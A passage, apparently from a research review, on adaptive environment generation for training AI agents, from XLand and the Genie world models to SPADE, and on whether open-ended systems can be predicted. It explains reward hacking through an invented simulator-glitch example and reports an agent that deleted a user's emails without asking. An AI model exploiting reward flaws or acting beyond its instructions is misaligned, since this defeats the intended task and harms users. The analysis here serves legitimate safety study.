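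The filter's thresholds also change during training. Stooke and colleagues trained a population of agents, each with its own thresholds, and periodically compared the agents on a separate set of validation tasks. When one agent was at least as good as another across the range of scores and better somewhere in it, a copy of the better agent, with slightly altered thresholds, replaced the weaker one. An agent's training distribution therefore depended on its own scores, random changes to the thresholds and its rivals' performance.

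They repeated the process for five generations. Each new generation began by imitating the previous generation's best agent, which also joined the pool of other players. Part of the environment therefore consisted of policies that earlier training had produced, and nobody could have listed those policies before training began.

Each agent trained on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips at about 50,000 steps per second, so 20 billion steps took four to five days. Over the generations, opponents became stronger, games became more competitive, and agents had to change more things in the world to earn any reward. Nobody had programmed these trends. In one comparison after 20 billion steps, removing the adaptive filter cut the agents' 10th-percentile score, which reflects their weaker tasks, by about 65 per cent, and removing the population-based adjustments cut it by about 20 per cent. The final agent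 earned at least some reward on every held-out test task that a human could solve.

Some of the agent's behaviour had no obvious source in any single task. In one test, the agent played opponents it had never trained against. It could earn its reward with either of two spheres, and an opponent wanted one of them. As training went on, the agent increasingly chose the uncontested sphere, although this did not reliably raise its return. Stooke and colleagues attribute the change to the shifting mix of training tasks.

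### AdA: hidden rules and repeated trials

The first XLand agents had a single attempt at an unfamiliar task. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) extended the environment to XLand 2.0 and used it to train an agent called AdA to work out unfamiliar rules by trial and error.

XLand 2.0 adds production rules, each with a condition and a result. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, a purple cube replaces them both. A game can contain several rules, and the environment can hide all or part of each one from the agent. These additions bring the number of possible tasks to more than 10⁴⁰.

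AdA gets several trials at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after each trial, but the agent keeps its memory. Suppose the agent needs a purple cube, and only one pair of objects will produce it. In the first trial it may combine the wrong pair, which then vanishes, so it can no longer make the cube in that trial. In the second it can try another pair, and in later trials it can fetch the right objects by a shorter route. Bauer and colleagues observed roughly this sequence in a test task called Wrong Pair Disappears. The network's weights stay fixed during such a test, so the agent holds whatever it learns about the task in its memory.

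Bauer and colleagues drew the training tasks from a pre-generated pool, which combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games to give 25 billion tasks. They compared uniform sampling from this pool with two adaptive methods. One was a version of the XLand filter whose control policy does nothing. The other was robust PLR, the replay method in which the agent trains only on stored levels. For robust PLR, they scored each task by the agent's estimated regret in the last trial alone, to find tasks that remained difficult after the agent had had time to adapt.

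Filtering and replay both did much better than uniform sampling, and replay did better than filtering when agents had many trials. With both methods, the selected tasks became more complex as the agent improved. Bauer and colleagues used a single training seed for each comparison, which they justify by the small differences they saw between seeds.

Extra trials improved AdA's score on more than 80 per cent of the test tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved over successive trials about as fast as human players. The human players solved a few of these tasks that AdA could not. One of them requires using an object as a tool to move another, a situation that Bauer and colleagues describe as extremely rare in XLand.

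The main single-player agent could have trained on only about 5 per cent of the pool of 25 billion tasks. It trained for 100 billion steps, and the shortest trial takes 75, so even one trial of minimum length per task would have covered no more than that. Such a large pool could still leave this gap because what the agent learned depended far more on which situations were common than on how many were possible.

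### From Genie 1 to Genie 4

Someone had to write the code for XLand's ramps, gadgets and production rules. A world model learns from recordings how scenes change. It is a network that estimates

p(x_{t+1} | x₁, …, x_t, a_t)

which is the probability of each possible next frame x_{t+1}, given the frames so far and the latest action a_t. The network generates a frame, adds it to the history and repeats the process. In terms of the earlier maze, it replaces the transition function and the observation function. It does not have to contain a map. If the player turns away from a tree, the tree will still be there afterwards only if the network makes proper use of the earlier frames.

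Training such a network normally requires video in which every action is labelled, but most video on the internet has no action labels. *Genie* (2024) avoids this requirement with a latent action model, a component that learns to compress the change from one frame to the next into a discrete code. If characters in many videos move to the right, one code may come to stand for moving right without anyone defining it. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, points out that people cannot specify these codes directly. The first Genie had 11 billion parameters and could start a world from text, a photograph or a sketch.

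Google DeepMind (2024) presented Genie 2 as a source of three-dimensional environments for training and evaluating agents. The model generated each environment from a single image and responded to a keyboard and mouse. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) announced a model that starts from a text prompt and runs in real time at 24 frames per second. Users could also type in events, such as rain or the arrival of an animal, while the world was running. According to PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google’s Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025), Google acknowledged that the model allowed only a limited range of actions and had trouble with interactions between several agents, with written text and with the geography of real places. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced that paying subscribers in the United States could use a prototype based on Genie 3.

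On 27 October 2026, DeepMind gave selected testers access to Genie 4, which starts from text or an image. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026), users control it by keyboard and typed instructions, and the model generates sound and speech along with the picture. Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) reports that objects can shift or change appearance after long exploration or complicated edits, and that complex physical interactions, legible text and accurate sound are still research problems.

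Published figures for how long these worlds last are hard to compare. Two Indian newspaper articles, *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* in The Indian Express and *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* in The Free Press Journal, give a duration for Genie 4 that is twice the figure in Mynavi News.

| Model | Duration | What the figure describes | Source |
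|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 2 | 10 to 20 seconds | length of interaction | PetaPixel |
| Genie 3 | a few minutes | consistency of the world | Parker-Holder and Fruchter |
| Genie 3 | about a minute | visual memory | PetaPixel |
| Genie 3 in Project Genie | 60 seconds, later up to 3 minutes | limit on one session | Mynavi News |
| Genie 4 | up to 2 minutes | consistency of the scene | The Indian Express, The Free Press Journal |
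| Genie 4 | about a minute | continuous control | Mynavi News |

Mynavi News attributes its figure to Google's model page, so it is the safer figure for how long a user can currently steer a Genie 4 world. The newspapers may be describing something else, because they call two minutes double Genie 3's limit. A one-minute limit matches Genie 3's visual memory but not the "few minutes" in the Genie 3 announcement. Genie 4 did not extend the length of a session. When Google opened Genie 4 to subscribers in November, it kept Genie 3 available for people who wanted to explore for longer.

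### Training inside a learned simulator

A world model can produce scenes for an agent to act in, but an agent also needs rewards. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, a system that learns both the simulator and the rewards from recordings. Its training has three stages:

1. One network, the tokenizer, learns to compress video frames. A second, the dynamics model, learns to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions.
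2. The developers add a policy and a reward model to the dynamics model and train them on particular tasks.
3. The policy acts inside the world model, and reinforcement learning improves it using the predicted rewards.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview since updated to include Dreamer 4, describes how that system used a world model to learn the video game Minecraft. The world model was trained on 2,500 hours of people playing, with their keyboard and mouse actions but no rewards. The policy first learned to imitate the players, then practised inside the world model without any further experience of the real game. This world model generates experience more slowly than those of earlier Dreamer systems.

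Dreamer 4 learns its simulator before the policy starts practising in it, so the simulator does not adapt to the agent. Only the situations the agent reaches inside it change. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) makes training respond to the agent by applying prioritised level replay to a world model. The method stores layouts when the environment is a maze, but here each entry is a starting state s₀ and a number of steps h. To replay an entry, the algorithm puts the world model in state s₀ and runs it forward for h steps while the agent acts. The chance of replay depends on the entry's score and on how long ago the algorithm last used it.

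An entry might be a 60-step run from an open doorway. Replaying it may not give the agent the same experience, because the agent may act differently and a world model that samples its predictions at random may fill in an unseen room differently.

*SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) describes a training loop for DeepMind's agent of the same name, which plays three-dimensional video games. Google's Gemini model sets a task and scores the agent's attempt, and the agent then trains on its own scored attempts. DeepMind has run this loop in Genie 3 worlds as well as in ordinary games. In a Genie 3 world, one learned model generates the scene and another, Gemini, scores the attempt. XLand's program can check exactly whether a sphere is near a cube, but Gemini may wrongly accept a failed attempt, and the agent then learns from that attempt as though it had succeeded.

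### Training, rehearsal and demonstration

An agent can also act in a generated world without learning, if its weights stay fixed. At Genie 3's launch, The Tech Portal's *Google newly released Genie 3 can create virtual environments from text prompts* (2025) reported that DeepMind had used the model to train an earlier SIMA agent. But the article describes the agent walking to particular objects in virtual warehouses, which could equally have been a test.

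The public evidence for Genie 4 is similar. The Free Press Journal reports DeepMind's suggestion that Genie 4's worlds could train agents like SIMA, which is a proposal rather than a result. Mynavi News describes a robotics experiment in which the model Gemini 4 Argon divided a task into steps and passed them as text to Genie 4, which generated video of a humanoid robot playing draughts. The experiment shows that Genie 4 can depict a plan, but a robot would still have to learn from the footage and then play on a real board.

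*Dream to Remember* (2026) reports a modest use of imagined experience in training. A robot's policy may get worse at old tasks while it learns new ones, so it rehearses the old ones inside a world model. One of the world models, A2World, did not consistently generate complete, successful attempts on a set of unseen tasks, but it did generate plausible transitions from one moment to the next, which were good enough for rehearsal. The paper distinguishes this from learning an entirely new task in imagination, which would demand more of the simulator.

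### How simulator errors become training data

An agent that practises in a learned simulator learns from the simulator's mistakes as well as its correct predictions, and nothing during training distinguishes the two. Small mistakes can also grow, because the model builds each frame on the previous ones. Suppose that in every frame there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an important object moves or vanishes for no reason. At 24 frames per second, the scene would stay intact for ten seconds 79 per cent of the time, for one minute 24 per cent and for two minutes 6 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a model can look excellent in a short clip and still be unsuitable for practising a long task. Dreamer 4's dynamics model uses a training method called shortcut forcing partly to stop errors from accumulating.

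Reinforcement learning adds a further problem, because it searches for whatever earns the most. The return that a policy π earns in the simulator can be written as

Û(π) = U(π) + e(π)

where U(π) is what the policy would earn in the real environment and e(π) is the simulator's error. Training increases the sum. It therefore favours policies that the simulator overrates as well as policies that work.

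Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for getting through a locked door. Fetching the key works 60 per cent of the time, both in the simulator and in reality. But in the simulator, the door disappears 70 per cent of the time when the agent looks away and back. In training, looking away earns 0.7 on average and fetching the key earns 0.6, so the agent learns to look away, which earns nothing in reality. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the reward or environment instead of doing the intended task. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* raises the same concern about Genie 4, that an agent could become very good at problems that exist only in the simulation.

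An adaptive curriculum could make this worse. If the door disappears in half of the agent's attempts, the level has a success rate of 0.5 and the highest possible learnability, so the generator will keep returning to it. MaxMC, the score that uses the agent's best past return, can also be misled, because one lucky glitch can set a high record and make it look as if the agent still has a lot to learn on that level. These problems follow from the formulas, and how often they happen in practice would depend on the world model.

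Hand-written simulators have faults too. Stooke and colleagues found that one XLand test task was impossible because a rare physics bug placed the object outside the area players could reach. A programmer can usually correct such a bug in the code. A world model's errors come from its learned weights and may appear only after particular sequences of frames, so they are harder to find and there is no single line of code to correct.

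### Levels without a list of parameters

Because a program builds every XLand task from known parts, Stooke and colleagues could measure how much two tasks differ. They define the distance between two goals as the fraction of possible situations in which one goal earns a reward and the other does not. For example, the goals "hold the sphere" and "hold the sphere near the pyramid" depend on two relations: whether the player is holding the sphere and whether the sphere is near the pyramid. Each can be true or false, so there are four possible situations. The goals disagree only when the player is holding the sphere away from the pyramid, so the distance is 1/4. Such measures let the researchers count games, keep training tasks away from test tasks and describe how the training distribution changed.

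The researchers could also be certain that some situations had never occurred in training. The program always connected XLand's floors with ramps, so a test world without a ramp was new to the agent. In one such world, the agent threw objects around until a slab came to rest against the upper floor, froze the slab in place and climbed it.

With a Genie model, the closest equivalent of the level parameters θ is the combination of the prompt, the random numbers the model draws and its billions of weights. Together with the player's actions, these determine what happens, but nobody can tell from them whether a building has a second exit or a task is solvable. Two quite different prompts may produce nearly the same challenge. Typed instructions can also change the world partway through.

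A maze layout also fixes what is around every corner before the agent moves, whereas a world model may generate that part of the scene only when the agent gets there. A complete description of the generated world would have to cover every possible sequence of actions. With five possible key presses per frame, one minute at 24 frames per second allows 5¹⁴⁴⁰ sequences, or about 10¹⁰⁰⁶. A maze also allows a vast number of sequences, but its 169 tiles and a few rules of movement are enough to work out the result of any of them.

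The announcements of the first two Genie models promise an "endless variety" of environments. Even if that is right, some kinds of environment may be much rarer than others, and AdA's trouble with tools shows how much that can matter. Developers could estimate how common each kind is by generating many worlds from a fixed set of prompts and sorting the worlds into categories. The estimates would miss any category the developers hadn't thought to look for, and would go out of date once a generator started choosing prompts in response to the agent.

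## How do language models write their own training environments?

A language model, which is a neural network trained to continue text, can write environments as computer programs. Researchers can read these programs, whereas nobody can read the rules of a Genie world, which lie in the network's weights. Researchers can also repeat a run exactly and use ordinary code to check whether the agent succeeded.

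### An environment as a program

Many of these programs have two main functions. reset() sets up the starting situation, and step() takes the agent's action and returns what the agent sees next, its reward and whether the attempt has ended. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a word-guessing game. Calling reset() picks a hidden five-letter word. Each call to step() compares a guess with that word, returns feedback on each letter and gives a reward of 1 for the right answer. The game ends after six guesses.

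A language model that writes environments as code can produce a wider range of levels than PAIRED or XLand could. PAIRED's generator could only place walls, a start and a goal, and XLand's could only combine parts that its programmers had supplied. A language model can also change the rules, the rewards and the checker that decides whether the agent has succeeded. In principle, it can write any environment that a computer can simulate.

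In practice, a language model's abilities and tendencies limit which environments it writes, and some environments are hard to express in code. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) gives search engines as an example and proposes that a language model imitate their responses instead. This approach covers more kinds of environments but gives up exact repeatability.

Faldor and colleagues introduced OMNI-EPIC, an early system of this type, in 2024. As Liu and colleagues describe it, a language model writes environments as code, and a fixed judge model accepts only those it rates as interesting. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* objects that this method finds good environments one at a time, without arranging them so that each prepares the agent for the next.

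The paper's own system, DiCode, arranges its levels to prepare an agent for Craftax, a survival game in which players gather resources, make equipment and fight their way down through dungeon floors. To write a new level, DiCode:

1. picks a parent level that the agent solves at least half the time, provided that the agent solves any existing children of that level less than a quarter of the time;
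2. gives a language model the parent's description and the agent's success rates, and has it describe a new level;
3. has the model turn the description into code that sets the starting situation, the rules and the goal;
4. runs the code briefly and discards it if it crashes.

In one early level, the agent practised making iron armour with workstations already built and resources close by. When the agent did well, the model wrote a child level that removed these aids and added to the objective.

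After two billion training steps, DiCode's agents had a mean return of 48.55 on unseen Craftax worlds, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative. They defeated an enemy called the gnome warrior in 15 per cent of attempts, while the other methods' agents never did. The language model's weights stayed the same throughout, so it could adapt the levels to the agent only through the information in its prompt. Removing the parent level and the success rates from the prompt cut the return to 41.12, no better than ordinary training on Craftax. Smaller language models also wrote less useful levels. The return was 45.88 with an 80-billion-parameter model and 44.38 with a 30-billion-parameter one, both lower than with the standard 235-billion-parameter model.

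DiCode works within limits that people set. Its agents spend a fifth of their training on the ordinary game, and its levels run on Craftax's engine, so the language model can change how much damage a weapon does but can't add new physics. DiCode also needed a large bonus for completing a level's goal. Without it, agents collected the game's easy early rewards instead of pursuing the goal, and the generator had no way to distinguish levels that were too hard from levels the agents weren't attempting.

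### Proposers and solvers

In DiCode, a language model writes levels for a separate, much simpler game-playing agent. In proposer-solver self-play, the agent is also a language model. The proposer creates tasks, the solver tries to solve them, and both improve through reinforcement learning.

Liu and colleagues describe two versions from 2025. In Absolute Zero, a single model both proposes tasks and solves them. In R-Zero, the proposer and the solver start as copies of the same model and then train separately. Methods in this family start with few or no human-written examples and reward the proposer for tasks near the limit of the solver's ability. They estimate that limit from signs such as how often the solver succeeds.

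Most of these systems generate single problems with one reward at the end, not worlds that change as the agent acts. Because the proposer and solver have roughly the same knowledge, training can amplify the errors they share, and the proposer has trouble posing challenges beyond that knowledge, a limit researchers call the "invisible leash".

### Environments finished before training

Much of the recent work concerns agents that use software tools, for example to change a booking or process a refund. The systems differ in how closely the generator adapts to the agent, and in the simplest ones it does not adapt at all.

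*Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generates every environment before training begins. A language model starts from the names of 100 popular websites and writes 1,000 scenarios, such as an online shop, with ten user tasks for each. It then designs a database to support the tasks, fills it with sample records, and writes the agent's tools and code that compares the database before and after each attempt. If any of this code crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times. A second language model decides the reward using the results of the comparison code and a record of the agent's actions.

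The average environment has about 35 tools and nearly 2,000 lines of code. Generating a hundred with GPT-5 cost about $57. Agents that trained only in these environments improved on three outside tests of tool use. *EnvScaler* (2026) takes a similar approach on a smaller scale, building 191 environments from existing task sets.

Anyone with the files can inspect a frozen collection of this kind as easily as a fixed dataset, for example by counting the shops and travel agencies before an agent uses any of them. Wang, Xu and colleagues did some of this counting and capped the most common categories, because a few types would otherwise have dominated the collection.

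### Rounds of diagnosis and repair

A generator can adapt its tasks to the agent at intervals. Researchers train the agent for a while, look for its weaknesses, generate tasks that address them, and train it again.

*Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University and ByteDance's Seed laboratory, starts with 1,978 environments and 19,822 tools. A research agent fills the environments' databases by searching the web for real data on each theme. The system often makes a task by running a plausible sequence of tool calls, recording the result and then having a language model write a request that those calls would satisfy. Between training rounds, it tests the agent being trained on fresh tasks and generates more tasks in the areas where that agent does badly.

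Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvolve*, look for three signs of weakness in the agent's attempts:

- the agent fails a task that it recently passed;
- it both passes and fails the same task in one batch of attempts;
- it uses a pattern of actions that rarely appears in training, for example in less than 5 per cent of cases.

A language model reads the flagged attempts, explores the same environment again and writes new tasks based on what it finds, without changing the environment itself.

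Yang and colleagues measured how much each stage added to a 4-billion-parameter agent's average score on two tests. The untrained agent scored 21.6. Training on an initial set of generated tasks raised this to 43.3, adding tasks from random exploration raised it to 45.4, and directing the exploration with the three signs raised it to 49.4. About 86 per cent of the improvement came from the first two stages, whose tasks did not depend on the agent.

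In *EvoMCP*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a large model to revise tasks and demonstrate solutions, then trained a smaller student to imitate the demonstrations. Only the student's weights changed. After three rounds, its success rate on the Toolathlon test rose from 36.9 to 53.4 per cent, and it gained 10.2 and 12.6 points on two other tests. But the student's weaknesses were diagnosed on the same benchmark tasks that produced these scores, so the new tasks were aimed at the test, and the gains may overstate how much the student would improve elsewhere.

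### Training the generator too

The generators described so far for tool use rely on models whose weights stay fixed. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, train the generator as well. It writes a batch of similar tasks with answers or checkers, and the agent attempts them. If the agent succeeds on k of n tasks, its estimated success rate is p̂ = k/n, and the generator's reward is

R = exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²)

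The reward is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, and β determines how quickly it falls on either side. The reward ranks tasks in the same order as learnability, because p(1−p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)². The generator then trains on its own tasks, with more weight on those with high rewards.

Success rates from a few attempts are noisy, so the generator can learn from luck. Guo and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that it will rank two types of task in the wrong order:

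4 exp(−(2/9)(Δ₂ − Δ₁)²n)

Here Δ is the distance between a task type's true success rate and 0.5. If the true rates are 0.5 and 0.8, the limit drops below 5 per cent only after about 220 attempts at each type. Mistakes may be much rarer than the limit, but for small batches the limit is too high to be very reassuring.

Guo and colleagues report better results than a fixed set of tasks from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 3.3 times less generated data.

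### SPADE: one model in two roles

In SPADE, the same language model acts as the designer, which writes the environments, and the agent, which learns to solve them. Its instructions determine which role it takes. Both roles use the same weights, so every update to the agent also changes the designer.

In the main experiments, the environments are text-based games that exercise skills such as logical deduction and spatial reasoning. A cycle has five steps:

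1. The designer receives a document sampled from a collection of 15,000 mathematics and science texts, along with earlier environments that scored well. It writes a new game as a Python program.
2. The system runs the program briefly and discards it if it fails.
3. The designer reads the program and writes a hint of a few sentences. The hint may explain a strategy but must not give the answer.
4. The agent plays the game 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it.
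5. The system rewards the agent for solving the game without the hint, rewards the designer for the quality of the game and updates the shared weights.

The agent trains on each set of 24 games for four rounds, and then the designer replaces them all.

Part of the designer's reward is the hint gap:

hint gap = average return with the hint − average return without it

The agent with a hint serves the same purpose as PAIRED's antagonist. When the unaided agent fails a game and the agent with a hint succeeds, that success shows the game is solvable.

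The rest of the reward is a difficulty target. A game gets full marks on this part if the agent wins it 40 to 60 per cent of the time, and fewer the further its win rate is from that range. Liu and colleagues scale both parts to between 0 and 1, then weight the hint gap at 0.4 and the difficulty target at 0.6. The table gives the scores of five invented games. It assumes that a win earns 1, a loss earns 0 and any hint gap above 0.15, the scale used in the paper, gets full marks.

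| Game | Win rate without hint | Win rate with hint | Hint-gap score | Difficulty score | Designer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half solved, useful hint | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | **1.0** |
| Half solved, useless hint | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Solved only with the hint | 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Never solved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The designer earns more reward for a game that the agent wins half the time, even if the hint is useless, than for a game that the agent can solve only with help. The difficulty target therefore has more influence than the hint gap, and this was especially true for small models. For models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the average hint gap was negative for long stretches, so the hints were making the agent do worse. SPADE counts a negative gap as zero, so during those stretches the designer learned mostly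 from the difficulty target.

### SPADE against fixed environments

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters, and compared SPADE with two fixed sets of environments. The same Qwen3 model wrote one set in advance. The other, RLVE, contains 400 environments that people engineered by hand. RLVE's types of problem stay the same during training, but it adjusts their difficulty to the agent.

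The scores below are averages over eight tests: two mathematics competitions, a set of science questions, a programming test and four groups of automatically generated puzzles.

| Training | 4B | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| Fixed set written by the same model | 39.9 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| RLVE | 42.5 | 53.8 | 53.0 |
| SPADE | **44.1** | **55.5** | **58.3** |

SPADE had the highest average at every size, and its lead over RLVE grew from 1.6 points at 4B to 5.3 at 30B. The lead grew partly because RLVE lowered the 30B model's scores on both mathematics competitions by about four points. At the two smaller sizes, RLVE did better than SPADE on those competitions.

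About four-fifths of SPADE's 8.1-point gain at 30B came from the four groups of puzzles, the tests that most resemble the games it trained on. Some of the improvement carried over to less similar work. The science score rose from 70.4 to 75.8 and the programming score from 43.2 to 47.3, but the mathematics scores rose by only about one point.

Liu and colleagues also used SPADE to generate tool-use environments. This raised the 30B model's score on ACEBench-Agent, a test of multi-step tool use, from 62.0 to 75.9. Here they compared SPADE with scores quoted from other papers instead of retraining a fixed-environment system. On BFCL, a test of calling software functions over several turns, the 8B version of SPADE scored 41.8. The published scores for 8B models were 41.9 for EnvScaler, 44.5 for Agent-World and 45.0 for Agent World Model. The systems used different starting models, training budgets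 and versions of the test, so these scores can't be used to rank the methods or to tell whether a generator that adapts at every step is better for tool use than one that stops before training begins.

### Removing parts of SPADE

Liu and colleagues tested which parts of the system matter by repeating the 30B games experiment with some parts removed. They also measured the diversity of the environments with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a sample effectively contains. Dividing the score by the sample size gives a number close to 1 if all the environments differ and close to 0 if they are nearly identical.

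| Version | Average test score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Full SPADE | 58.3 | 0.68 |
| No memory of earlier environments | 53.2 | 0.69 |
| No outside documents | 53.5 | 0.04 |
| No designer training and no memory | 40.5 | 0.70 |
| Fixed set written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 | not in the matched comparison |
| Untrained model | 50.2 | – |

Without designer training and memory, the model scored 9.7 points lower than it did before training. Its environments were no less diverse, so variety alone did not make them useful. Removing only memory left the model above its untrained score, which suggests that designer training matters a good deal, but measuring its separate effect would require testing a version with memory and no designer training.

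The comparison with the GPT-5.5 version has a similar problem, because that version used a different and stronger generator, produced all its environments in advance and had no memory. Any of these differences could explain SPADE's 5.3-point lead. Variety may also matter, since a set of environments generated before training scored only 0.12 for diversity. Liu and colleagues left this figure out of their main comparison because the set came from a different procedure.

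The table shows each version's results from the point in training where its average on the same eight tests was highest. This tends to inflate every version's scores, and it hides how they changed during training. The versions without memory or outside documents peaked at about step 111 of 400 and then declined, while full SPADE still scored well late in the run.

Another experiment changed only the designer's reward. It rewarded the designer for games on which the agent did better or worse than its recent average, which could favour games that were far too easy or far too hard. The score reached 55.9, a gain about 70 per cent as large as SPADE's.

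### How a generator runs out of ideas

A generator with only its own output to build on can repeat itself, as the version without outside documents did. Its diversity of 0.04 means that 100 environments were about as varied as four completely different ones. Between steps 290 and 312, the designer produced the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row.

The environments were repetitive from the start. In batches of 24, the effective number of distinct environments began at about 1.6, rose to 5.2 near step 100 and then fell back to about 2. The model's test scores peaked at almost the same time as the diversity. The designer's memory of earlier environments didn't prevent the collapse, because those environments came from the same narrow source. The difficulty target doesn't prevent this kind of collapse either, because it doesn't reward variety.

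With outside documents, the range of subjects stayed wide and steady. Mathematics made up about 30 per cent of the environments, physics 20 per cent and medicine 11 per cent. A simple classifier could barely distinguish environments generated in the first half of training from those generated in the second.

The difficulty of the environments changed during training. The share on which the agent won between 20 and 80 per cent of its attempts rose from 16 per cent in the first 40 steps to 31 per cent by the end. The share of physics problems whose opening text included the formula needed to solve them fell from 25 to 5 per cent. The instructions to the designer stayed the same throughout, so Liu and colleagues attribute these changes to the designer's training.

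Few other projects report measurements like these. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that researchers have established ways to check whether a generated environment is correct, but have done much less work on measuring diversity, complexity and realism. A generated maze can pass every check for errors even when the model has already produced the same maze many times.

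### What companies have made public

Liu and colleagues cite press reports that major AI laboratories have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on training environments. That figure doesn't show how many of the environments come from generators, or whether any of those generators respond to the model being trained.

According to Wang, Xu and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a process that created thousands of executable environments for its V3.2 model, and Alibaba's Qwen Tongyi team described one for producing examples that a model could imitate. Neither released its generation process or its environments, so outsiders can't count the types of task, inspect the checkers or measure diversity as Liu and colleagues did.

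Companies have also taken part in the research. Staff at ByteDance worked on Agent-World, staff at Alibaba on CoEvolve, and staff at Ant Group on EvoMCP. Researchers at the software company Snowflake helped build Agent World Model and released its code and environments. The agents in these papers have at most 30 billion parameters, and the results do not show that any company used the same methods to train its largest models.

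## How far can anyone predict what such a process will produce?

Researchers often describe POET, XLand and similar systems as open-ended, and some conclude that nobody can predict what an open-ended system will produce. Whether that follows depends on how they define the term. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposed a formal definition that researchers have since used in arguments about unpredictability.

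### Novelty and learnability

In this definition, a system produces a sequence of artifacts, which might be mazes, obstacle courses or successive versions of an agent. An observer studies the first t artifacts and then tries to predict a later one, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
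- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

E stands for the average over chance events, which an observer could estimate by watching many copies of the same system.

Under the novelty condition, if an observer's knowledge is frozen at time t, every future artifact is eventually followed by one that is harder for them to predict. Under the learnability condition, an observer who keeps studying the sequence gets better at predicting any given artifact still to come.

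A television showing random static fails the first condition. The picture always changes, but once the observer has learned the odds, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. Domain randomisation fails for the same reason, even though it can keep producing new mazes. If somebody keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of static, it fails the second condition, because seeing earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

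Whether the output seems new also depends on who is observing and what they are trying to predict. An expert Go player may find each new version of a self-taught Go program surprising and instructive. An observer who already knew perfect play, and predicted only how often the program would beat a perfect player, would find nothing new.

### Does unpredictability follow from the definition?

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, adopt this definition and conclude that open-ended AI systems are "intrinsically unpredictable". They focus mainly on agents built on language models. In their argument, a low loss means that the observer gave the artifact a high probability. The novelty condition then implies that there will always be later artifacts that seem less probable to an observer at time t than earlier ones. If the artifacts are scientific discoveries, one of them might help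 somebody make a biological weapon, and the observer at time t would find it hard to foresee which.

The derivation uses only the novelty condition, so it applies only to the frozen observer. An invented example shows how little it implies about an observer who keeps learning. Suppose a generator makes the stumps on each new obstacle course taller by the same average amount, plus some random jitter with a variance of 1. The observer doesn't know the amount and estimates it by fitting a straight line to the heights seen so far. The expected squared error is then

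1 + 1/t + 12(T − (t + 1)/2)² / (t(t² − 1))

| Courses the observer has seen | Error on course 11 | Error on course 51 | Error on course 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.47 | 26.2 | 109.3 |
| 50 | – | 1.08 | 1.55 |
| 99 | – | – | 1.04 |

The errors grow along each row, which satisfies the novelty condition, and shrink down each column, which satisfies learnability. Once the observer has seen two courses, the process counts as open-ended, although it is only a straight line with some noise. An observer who has seen 99 courses can predict the hundredth almost as accurately as the noise allows.

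The definition also admits much less predictable processes. If the loss were T² − t², both conditions would hold and the observer would keep learning, but the error on the next artifact would rise from 3 for the second artifact to 199 for the hundredth. We therefore can't tell from the definition whether an attentive observer's forecasts will get better or worse.

Hughes and colleagues point out that a system stops being open-ended for human observers if its artifacts become too complex for people to learn from. Their definition therefore excludes the most worrying case for human oversight, in which studying the system no longer helps.

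The part of the argument that is still correct is that errors grow with how far ahead someone has to predict. In the table, an observer who has to judge the hundredth course after seeing ten makes an error about a hundred times as large as that of an observer who can wait until the ninety-ninth. Sheth and colleagues are therefore right to worry about safety approvals given early and never revised.

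Their other arguments are weaker for the generators in this field. They contrast open-ended systems with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward gives observers some basis for prediction. But PAIRED and SPADE also use fixed rewards. PAIRED's adversary is always rewarded for estimated regret, and SPADE's designer is always rewarded for the same two things. Sheth and colleagues also describe an OpenClaw agent that began deleting a user's emails after its software condensed its working memory and dropped an instruction to ask first. That failure was serious and hard to foresee, but it came from a memory limit, not from newly generated tasks.

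Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, treat predictability as a question for experiment. They argue that the designer of an open-ended search has only indirect control, choosing the incentives and starting conditions while the search determines the products. Small changes at the start may have large effects later. But they also suggest that such a search may contain "higher-level regularities" that researchers could predict and use. Their examples from biology support both points. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, while cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage and had no effect on the problem they were meant to solve.

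### Do POET, XLand and SPADE keep producing novelty?

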